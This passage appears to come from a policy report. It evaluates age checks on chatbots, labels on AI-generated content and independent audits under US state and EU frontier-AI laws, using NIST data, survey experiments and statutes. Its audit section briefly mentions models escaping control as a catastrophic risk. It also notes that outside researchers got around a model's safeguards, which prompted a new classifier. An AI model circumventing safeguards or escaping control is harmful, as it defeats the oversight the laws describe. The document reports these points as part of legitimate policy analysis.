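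The error mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic chat. Its advisory board unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed the launch indefinitely, partly because of technical problems.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints about the opposite error from adults who were stuck in the teenage version and saw the correction process as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI's launch post and help page don't give an error rate for adults or for minors. The 12 percent figure may be out of date, since the company says it keeps refining the system.

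### How well software guesses age from a face

The best public figures come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests age-estimation software on millions of photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results, which NIST updated in August 2025. NIST calls it a false positive when a minor passes as old enough, but the same error is a false negative for a measure meant to protect minors.

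With a buffer age of 25, the most accurate of the 33 algorithms let through 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds, and the least accurate let through 52 percent. Younger teenagers are easier to identify as underage. An algorithm from Yoti, a British company, let through 6.7 percent of 17-year-olds but 1.0 percent of 14-year-olds.

The averages hide large differences by sex and region of birth. The next table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds whom four of the more accurate algorithms judged to be 25 or older.

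| Sex and region of birth | Idemia 002 | Regula 000 | Yoti 003 | Innovatrics 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, East Africa | 3 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| Girls, East Asia | 1.3 | 1.3 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Girls, Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Boys, East Africa | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Boys, East Asia | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Boys, Eastern Europe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The margins of error for East African girls are 2 to 4 points, so small gaps mean little. But all four algorithms missed girls more often than boys from the same region. A few other algorithms, including two from Neurotechnology, missed boys more often overall.

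A higher buffer age reduces these misses but sends more adults for another check. For an algorithm from Cognitec, raising the buffer from 22 to 28 cut the share of minors who passed from 3.0 to 0.1 percent and increased the share of adults sent for another check from 7.7 to 20.2 percent. NIST weighted every year of age from 18 to 71 equally, and people aged 18 to 27 make up 18.5 percent of that range, so the extra checks fall almost entirely on young adults.

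NIST tested newer software for the May 2026 edition of its results. The lowest rate of missed minors at a buffer age of 25 was 1.7 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Several algorithms had lower rates in the 2025 tables, so this figure probably comes from a different mix of photos or ages. The Onfido algorithm wrongly turned back 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men, among the lowest rates so far. If software tends to overestimate women's ages, that would explain why it misses more girls and stops fewer women.

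The Australian trial found smaller errors, with the best systems wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average in controlled conditions. It also found that some systems were less accurate for older adults, for non-Caucasian users, and for women and girls close to an age limit.

The age assurance trial reported no significant disparity between skin-tone groups. A later Guardian analysis of the trial's public data found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background (Biometric Update, *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*). The trial's director welcomed the analysis and said his team hadn't reported everything the data could show.

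Both findings could be correct, since people with similar skin tones can have very different ancestry. Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. They don't measure skin tone, partly because the software also responds to features such as the jaw and cheekbones.

None of these tests covers predicting age from behaviour, the method ChatGPT uses first. Persona took part in the Australian trial, but NIST's 2025 tables don't list any algorithm under its name.

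### Whether the restrictions reduce harm

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* says that the trial assessed whether age checks are technically workable, effective and private, and that policymakers must decide whether to restrict anything by age. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* made a broader claim, that the checks are "effective in protecting young Australians" from explicit and unsuitable content. A check can sort people correctly by age without the resulting restrictions benefiting anyone.

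OpenAI has started to publish tests of how its models respond to teenagers on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. These tests are closer to evidence on whether the restrictions reduce harm, because they check what the restricted version does. But they don't follow any teenagers, and the announcement includes no figures on harm before and after the restrictions.

There would be better evidence if the restrictions were introduced region by region, as a company can do with a filter. Researchers could then compare reported crises, hours of use and teenagers' own accounts of their wellbeing across regions. They would also have to follow the teenagers who leave Character.AI, because some may switch to a companion app with no safeguards.

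Age checks are still likely to have some benefit. A chatbot that declines sexual role-play with a 14-year-old prevents that conversation, at least on that service. The effect on emotional dependence is harder to judge, because long conversations with a chatbot may help one teenager and isolate another.

### Privacy and acceptability

People tend to support age checks in principle. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71 percent of American adults and 56 percent of teenagers favoured requiring people to verify their age before using social media. Respondents did not have to prove their own age to take part, and people may feel differently about age checks for a chatbot they have told about an illness or a divorce.

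In Sekhon and colleagues' framework, privacy falls mostly under ethicality, meaning how well a measure fits a person's values. People may care about who sees the information, how long they keep it and whether anyone can connect it to the person's conversations, as well as how much a check reveals. An unlinked selfie that never leaves the phone does much better on these points than a passport scan tied to a chat history.

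Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* gives the government an F for its age-check policy. The group, which campaigns for digital rights, argues that the policy gets Australians used to digital identification everywhere and that the technology is easy to circumvent. It also quotes the communications minister's claim that the trial shows user privacy "can be safeguarded". The trial's organisers are more cautious, saying in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* that they couldn't examine privacy and security deeply enough to clear all 48 participating companies.

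The fear of leaks is reasonable. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into an outside customer-support provider and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had sent their IDs to appeal a decision about their age. A service that checks most people by less intrusive means can therefore still accumulate identity documents through appeals.

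Quick deletion makes such a leak much smaller. Suppose the 4.5 million adults in the invented example each send a document at some point during one year. A contractor that deletes documents after seven days holds about 86,000 at a time on average, while one that keeps them for a year ends up holding all 4.5 million. Users have to trust that the deletion happens, so outside audits of contractors would help acceptability as well as security.

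### Who loses access

An adult without identity documents can often use a selfie instead. That works less well for adults who look young or whose age the software tends to underestimate, because they are most likely to need a document as a second proof. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document. A 19-year-old without a passport or driving licence may therefore be unable to prove they are an adult. ChatGPT might then keep them on its teenage version, with homework reminders and limits on some subjects, and a service that bans minors would exclude them.

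Age checks can also cut teenagers off from support. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, found in a 2025 survey that about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. Some of them may have had nobody else to talk to. The group nevertheless considers social AI companions too dangerous for anyone under 18. Both concerns can be justified, since a source of support can also be unsafe.

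Character.AI gave its teenage users less than four weeks' notice before ending their open-ended chats. Lowering the daily limit in stages may have softened the change, but it didn't replace the conversations. ChatGPT's approach keeps more of the support, because teenagers can still ask about loneliness or a family quarrel. Warnings to parents could save a life in a crisis, but they could also discourage teenagers who fear a parent from saying anything.

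### Laws in California, Australia and Congress

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Operators also need a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could effectively ban minors from using such chatbots.

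The signed law requires less of companies and puts fewer teenagers at risk of losing access. But many of its protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so a careless company has little reason to find it out. A second California law, signed the same month, may partly fix this. As signed, it requires that, from January 2027, operating systems and app stores request a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. Apps then don't need to check passports, but the age is still self-declared.

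Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. That law isn't aimed at chatbots, but separate industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. The online safety regulator, eSafety, warns parents that chatbots on Character.AI may give inaccurate or harmful responses.

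The furthest-reaching proposal in Congress is the GUARD Act, sponsored by senators from both parties. According to *OpenAI's adult mode hits second delay over child safety concerns* (2026), it would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, and impose criminal penalties on companies that knowingly give children chatbots capable of sexual content. It was still a bill in March 2026.

The main argument for such laws is that companies can reverse their own policies. OpenAI told its advisory board that it intended to go ahead with erotic chat despite the board's objections. A law also binds competitors, so a careful company doesn't lose teenage users to a careless one.

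One objection to the GUARD Act is that every adult would have to verify their age so that companies could exclude minors. Another is that a complete ban on minors would block harmless conversations along with dangerous ones. Both objections are weaker against SB 243, which lets minors keep using chatbots. The GUARD Act's wider ban would be easier to justify if restrictions prevented many serious injuries, but tests of face-estimation software don't measure that.

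### Verdict on age checks

- Effectiveness: Good software catches most minors, though prediction from behaviour reportedly missed about one in eight on ChatGPT. Accuracy doesn't show that the restrictions prevent harm. A comparison of teenagers with and without them would.
- Efficiency: Cheap for users when a selfie is enough, and worse when millions of adults have to send documents. OpenAI's false-positive rate for adults is needed to judge the balance.
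- Acceptability: Broad support in principle, with serious objections to identity documents and to companies analysing private chats for age. Surveys of chatbot users who have been through a check would be more useful than general polls.
- Access: Access to the system is good for most adults and poor for those who look young and lack documents. ChatGPT keeps teenagers on a restricted version, while Character.AI takes away its main function. Access to protection depends on catching minors and on their not moving elsewhere.
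- Equity: Face estimation often misses girls more than boys, and some groups by region of birth more than others. Young adults carry most of the extra checks. Error rates for prediction from behaviour, split by age, sex and background, would show whether it is any fairer.

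## Labelling AI-generated content

Labelling AI-generated pictures and articles is cheap, keeps almost nobody from using AI and has wide public support. The European Union and California now require some AI-generated content to carry a visible label or a hidden equivalent. Labels make people doubt what they see, but often regardless of whether it is true. In the most direct test, labels didn't make AI-written arguments less persuasive.

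### Visible labels, signed records and watermarks

| Mark | Making it | Reading it | Ordinary copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | A person or program adds words or an icon to the content or next to it | By eye or ear | A caption stays behind when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere |
| Signed record | Software writes the file's origin into its metadata (information stored with the file) and adds a digital signature | An app checks the signature and shows the record | A screenshot is a new file without the record, and some sites drop metadata from uploads |
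| Hidden watermark | The AI system slightly adjusts pixels, sound or word choice to form a pattern | A matching detector looks for the pattern | It usually survives a simple copy, but compression can weaken it |

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the picture is truthful. A missing record or watermark proves nothing, because the file may have lost it or come from a system that never adds one.

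### The law in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that an AI made them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it (a spell-check doesn't count) and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

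These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems that were already on the market have until December 2 to meet the marking duty under the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The same page explains that the Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. A private individual who makes a deepfake of a politician and posts it for no gain therefore has no duty under the Act to label it. The provider's hidden mark may still be in the file, but most viewers will never look for it.

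A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out how to comply. Signatories attach signed, time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA, an open standard for signed records, meets the code's criteria for metadata. The Act also requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to an analysis published by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, no existing technique has all four qualities.

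The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Midjourney and xAI, which run popular image generators, aren't on the list. They must still comply with the law, but have to show by other means that their marks are adequate.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, applies from the same day as Article 50. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, let users add a visible label, and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the origin data they find in a file and may not knowingly remove it. This addresses a weakness in Article 50, which doesn't itself require platforms to show users the marks.

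### Public support

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Only a minority were confident they could do so. Few AI safety measures start with so much goodwill, though wanting to know isn't the same as supporting a particular law.

Labels can be less popular with people who make content. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had labelled real photographs "Made with AI" after minor edits with AI tools, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The wording matters because people read "AI generated" as a description but "deepfake" or "manipulated" as a sign of intent to mislead, according to earlier research summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025).

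### Effects on belief, trust and sharing

*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

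People also trust honest content less when it is labelled as AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments in which more than 3,000 participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, even if the participants already suspected it. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when they believed that AI had made them. In another experiment, labels reduced trust in true headlines because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article.

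*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested AI labels on a large, nationally representative sample of UK adults. Participants rated a news article about a proposed policy as slightly less accurate when it carried an AI label, but they were no less likely to support the policy.

### Whether labels reduce persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion by giving 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author.

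The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95 percent interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the average effect. It also did not significantly change perceived accuracy or willingness to share. Few participants missed the label, since 94.6 percent of those told that an AI was the author believed it.

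This finding may not generalise far. "Expert AI model" is a more flattering description than a legal notice would use, and 31 percent of the people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the text. The researchers had also corrected factual errors and chosen topics on which few people have firm views. Older participants moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Still, there is little evidence that a small notice would protect voters from AI propaganda.

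### What happens to unlabelled falsehoods

When only some items carry a warning, people may assume that the rest have passed a check. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that it persists even after someone explains the labelling policy to participants. That evidence concerns warnings on disputed claims, whereas an AI label doesn't indicate that anything is false.

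*That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports a survey experiment on AI labels with over 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labelling an AI image made the accompanying claim seem less credible, whether it was true or false. Labelling also made false claims with human-made images seem more credible. Those images were correctly left unlabelled, so this side effect would remain even if platforms labelled every AI image without error.

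Whether labels reduce false belief overall then depends on how many false posts carry one. Let c be the share of false posts with a label, d the fall in belief for each labelled post, and g the rise for each unlabelled one. Labels reduce belief in false posts on average if

c > g / (d + g)

Suppose people believe 30 percent of the false posts they see when nothing is labelled. Once labelling starts, they believe 20 percent of false posts with a label and 33 percent of those without one, so d is 10 points and g is 3. Labelling then reduces belief in false posts overall if c, the share of false posts that carry a label, is above 23 percent. If AI produces only a sixth of false posts, even perfect labelling of AI content makes people believe slightly more falsehoods than before. The values of d and g are unknown outside experiments, and c probably varies a lot between platforms.

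### Labels as a tool of accountability

Defenders of labelling can reply that changing people's minds isn't its only purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* gives the aims of labelling as informed decisions and well-calibrated trust. On that view, the result of Gallegos and colleagues doesn't clearly show that labelling failed. Their messages were accurate, and a sound argument shouldn't become less convincing because a machine wrote it. They also say that labels can serve transparency and help people choose what to read.

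Marks can also help regulators, researchers and journalists establish that a clip came from an AI system, and sometimes which one. An advertising agency breaks the law by publishing an unlabelled deepfake, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the clip deceived anyone.

Accountability is a good reason to use signed records and watermarks. It is a weaker reason to use visible labels, which anyone can add or leave off. Privacy law also limits what the marks can do, because they should record how someone made the content without processing information about who made it. They can help hold a company responsible, but they won't identify an anonymous user. If accountability is the aim, it is more useful to measure how often investigators can trace AI content and how often regulators act on it, neither of which the experiments on belief measure.

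### Costs to platforms and publishers

A large developer can spread the cost of a watermark over billions of outputs. The European Commission (2026) lets start-ups rely on marks from the company whose model they use, provided those marks comply, so they don't have to develop their own. It also exempts some internal industrial uses, where the cost of marking would outweigh the benefit. About half of the code's roughly 190 signatories in July were small and recent companies, so such companies are evidently able to sign.

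Detection may be the more awkward part. Until there is a common standard for detecting watermarks, providers may use their own detectors as long as these work with other providers' tools. If they don't work together in practice, a platform or local newspaper may have to try several detectors to check a picture.

Small publishers also face a choice between labelling and review. Suppose a local news site publishes 40 AI-drafted notices a week about roadworks and council meetings. Labelling a notice takes seconds. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take almost seven hours a week, or about €200 at €30 an hour. A national newspaper already employs editors who can do the review, so it can publish AI-assisted text without a label. The small site has to pay for review, which also catches mistakes, or accept the loss of trust that labels can bring.

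### False accusations by AI-text detectors

Unlike tools that look for a watermark, detectors that judge writing style flag text that resembles AI writing, and some people naturally write that way. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language exam before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors attributed 61 percent of these essays to AI, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary.

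Some detectors are now far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors. But a detector with a low average error rate can still have a high rate for one group. Suppose a university checks 50,000 essays that students wrote without AI, 40,000 by native speakers and 10,000 by second-language writers. If its detector flags 0.5 percent of the native speakers' essays and 3 percent of the others, it flags 500 essays, or 1 percent overall. Second-language writers wrote 300 of those 500, though they wrote only a fifth of all the essays.

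An accusation can do serious harm even if a university later withdraws it. ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all cases after investigating. It stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

The provider marks required by Article 50 could reduce false accusations of using AI, because a watermark is much stronger evidence than writing style. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to guess from style, but many texts will have no readable mark, so teachers and employers may keep doing so.

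### People who use AI for disability or translation

The Commission's guidelines exempt some of the help that people with disabilities and second-language writers need. Grammar correction, transcription and translation require no mark, nor do communication aids that only turn a disabled person's own input into speech or text. An earlier draft would have required providers to mark AI translations, according to the law firm Covington.

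The line is harder to defend for rewriting. A woman with dyslexia might dictate a report and ask a chatbot to put it in order. If this changes the style and structure beyond minor correction, the provider must mark the text, even though every idea in it is hers. Readers won't see a machine-readable mark unless they check for one, but an employer who checks and gets a simple "AI-generated" result can't tell whether the chatbot helped her write or supplied the ideas. A record that distinguished AI editing from AI authorship would be fairer, but it would reveal more about how she works.

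### Verdict on content labels

- Effectiveness: Labels reduce belief in misleading images, but also in true content, and they did not reduce persuasion in the main experiment on it. Field data from platforms, including effects on unlabelled posts, are missing.
- Efficiency: Probably good for large developers, whose cost per item is tiny. Small publishers pay more in review time or lost trust. Reliable figures on compliance costs would help.
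- Acceptability: High among the public. Creators object when a label exaggerates what AI did, and surveys should ask them as well as their audiences.
- Access: Labels leave almost everyone free to use AI. Access to protection is patchy, because private deepfakes escape the EU's labelling duty, marks get lost, and hidden marks protect only people who check or whose platform checks for them.
- Equity: The EU's exemptions protect many disabled people and translators, though not those who need help with rewriting. Style-based detectors have been unfair to second-language writers. Current false-positive rates by first language and disability are needed before anyone uses such a tool to punish people.

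## Audits and size thresholds in frontier AI laws

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond California and New York, which regulate the same companies but don't require an audit. Much of an audit's cost is the same for a small company as for a large one, so Illinois exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less. The exemption spares small companies a heavy burden but gives less protection to the people their models could harm.

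### What the auditor checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a developer's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is narrower and checks whether a company has done what one section of the Act requires.

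That section requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, the kind of policy that Alaga and colleagues' rubric grades. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the models its own staff use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

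The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

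A company can pass this audit with a weak framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly leaves the company to decide how strict to be. If a company commits in its framework to spend two days testing whether each new model could help with biological weapons, it follows the framework by spending two days, even if a proper test takes two months.

A yearly audit can also come too late. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so an auditor might report on a model that the company has already replaced. The Act doesn't require companies to get the auditor's approval before releasing a model.

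### Which companies the laws cover

Illinois defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers need a framework and an audit. The others must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

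The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the same two thresholds. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but a company could truthfully report that it used none. The Legislature's earlier *SB 1047* would have gone further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

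New York's RAISE Act originally used computing power to decide which developers were large. An amendment this year replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers under the law. A hospital with a chatbot built on Claude therefore has no duties under the law.

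The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) used the same threshold to define the models in its expert survey. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

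| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | From 2028 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | No |

### Why small companies are exempt

Suppose an audit costs $5 million regardless of the developer's size. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 million, 1 percent at $500 million and 0.01 percent at $50 billion. The smallest company might have to dismiss its safety team to pay the auditor. If the law covered only companies with revenue of at least $500 million, the audit would cost each of them 1 percent of revenue or less.

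Revenue is a poor measure of what a frontier developer can afford. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Any company that trains a model this large therefore has access to a lot of money, and a $5 million audit would add less than 4 percent to the cost of training. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could easily pay for the audit, yet a revenue threshold exempts it.

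New York's amendment also adopted a revenue test. A company that spends heavily on computing but earns little could have counted as large under the old test but doesn't under the new one. The revenue test is easy to apply, but it suits a struggling start-up much better than a rich laboratory that hasn't started selling.

### Dangerous models from small developers

A model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on its developer's sales. In SB 53, the California Legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepts that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that another law may then be needed.

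That future may not be far off. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. As training methods improve, developers will also need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a model as capable as today's largest could eventually be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Its developer would then not have to file even the short report or report incidents.

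The Illinois definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training and in later modifications. It isn't clear whether the definition covers a start-up that trains away the safeguards of a very large open-weight model, because the start-up did only the last and cheapest part of the training. Even if it does, the start-up's low revenue would exempt it from the audit.

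A law could require an audit of any company whose model shows dangerous capabilities in a test, and public money could pay for the audit if the company is small. This would direct audits at the risk, but would require testing many harmless models first. The EU's approach, which lets a regulator add a particular model to the list, is cheaper but works only if the regulator finds out about the model in time.

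### What compliance costs

No company has yet paid for an audit under the Illinois law, so all cost figures are forecasts. They often come from people with an interest in the result, since developers who oppose a law gain from a high estimate, its supporters gain from a low one, and law firms and auditors sell the compliance work. An estimate is more useful if it separates the auditor's fee from the staff time spent preparing and leaves out tests the company would have run anyway.

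The Act also requires large developers to share the state's cost of administering it. A large developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, which is little for a company earning $50 billion. If an audit cost $5 million, paying the fine would be cheaper. Most large developers would probably still comply, because customers and investors would hear about the violation.

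Whether audits are worth the money depends on how much they reduce the risk. They are worth their cost if

Δp > nF / D

where Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of a disaster, n is the number of companies audited, F is the cost of each audit, and D is the damage the disaster would do. If six companies pay $5 million each and the disaster would cost $1 billion, the Act's own threshold for property damage, audits must cut the yearly chance by at least 3 percentage points. For a disaster costing $100 billion, a cut of 0.03 points is enough. So even an expensive audit can be efficient if it makes a very large disaster slightly less likely, but nobody has measured Δp.

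Companies can save money by complying with several laws at once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as largely harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. However, Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois also requires a new disclosure statement every year, while New York requires one every two years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. These differences add paperwork, but large developers can probably manage it.

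Illinois would let developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, if that law also requires independent audits. Illinois has no such provision for the EU's rules, so a developer could reuse the work it did for Europe but would still need an Illinois audit.

### What 76 experts thought in 2024

Before any of these laws passed in its present form, Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 measures for reducing systemic risks from general-purpose AI. They approached 303 people, of whom 76 completed the survey, with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Participants rated each measure against four kinds of risk and chose the ten they thought would work best together.

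Between 62 and 87 percent of survey respondents, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that third-party audits before a model's release would be effective. Almost two-thirds put such audits in their top ten measures. Uuk and colleagues also report that 98 percent considered them technically feasible, but this counts everyone who did not mark them "not feasible", an option meant for measures whose science was too immature. The figure therefore doesn't show that respondents thought audits were affordable or easy to organise.

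The experts were making a prediction, so their agreement isn't evidence of prevented harm. If 87 percent of doctors expect a new drug to work, it won't necessarily cure 87 percent of patients, and it might cure none. Participants also had to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice.

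The panel was also unbalanced, with only six participants from industry. About 12 percent of the people approached in industry took part, compared with about 28 percent of the academics and non-profit staff. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation. People in industry might have been more sceptical or known more about the practical difficulties.

The experts also rated a different kind of audit from the yearly compliance check that Illinois chose. In theirs, auditors with enough technical access to test a model would judge its safety before release. An outside review of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities is closer to the Illinois audit, and 63 to 83 percent of the experts thought that would be effective. But neither figure measures their opinion of a yearly compliance check.

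Incident reporting did slightly better than audits, at 70 to 91 percent, and whistleblower protection got 66 to 75 percent. California already requires both incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The value of an audit requirement in Illinois therefore depends on how much it adds to these cheaper measures, but the survey didn't cover that.

### What outside checks have found so far

Outside tests of frontier models find problems and can change what a company does. For example, after Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block their method, though this case doesn't show that the outside test prevented any harm.

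But such tests examine a model, and a compliance auditor might not repeat them. The more likely benefit of an Illinois audit is that the auditor can see records that companies don't publish. For example, Anthropic hasn't published a false-negative rate for its revised biology filter. If its framework relied on the filter to keep risk down, an auditor could ask for the evidence. The public might still not see the figure, because the company can redact the report to protect trade secrets or public safety.

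Once audits begin, the state could count the material deviations auditors find, how many of them companies correct, and how long the corrections take. It could also check whether audits missed the causes of later incidents. From January 2029, an Illinois agency must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents. With only a handful of companies and, one hopes, very few incidents, these reports are unlikely to show whether audits prevent disasters, but they could show whether companies keep their promises, which would be useful in itself.

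### Who chooses the auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in many industries. The Illinois Act partly addresses this problem by barring the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and by prohibiting fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't limit how many years the same firm can do the job, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

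California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors can't review their own work or audit a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. Their reports must state what they couldn't examine. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so they can join the company soon afterwards.

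A second law lets California designate independent verification organisations, which must show that they can assess AI risks and are not controlled by the companies they assess. Developers do not have to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the scheme voluntary. California has therefore done more than Illinois to decide who can audit, but less to ensure that audits happen.

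The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that auditing lacks objective standards, so a registry could produce poor audits and breed distrust. The worry is reasonable, and several experts consulted by Uuk and colleagues also mentioned the lack of standard evaluation methods. The final version of the bill moved the start date from 2027 to 2029. Illinois has less time, because its audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" from 2028, when few such standards may exist for frontier AI.

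It would be a stronger safeguard if the state assigned auditors and billed developers for the audits. Illinois already plans to divide its administrative costs among developers, so it could collect audit fees the same way.

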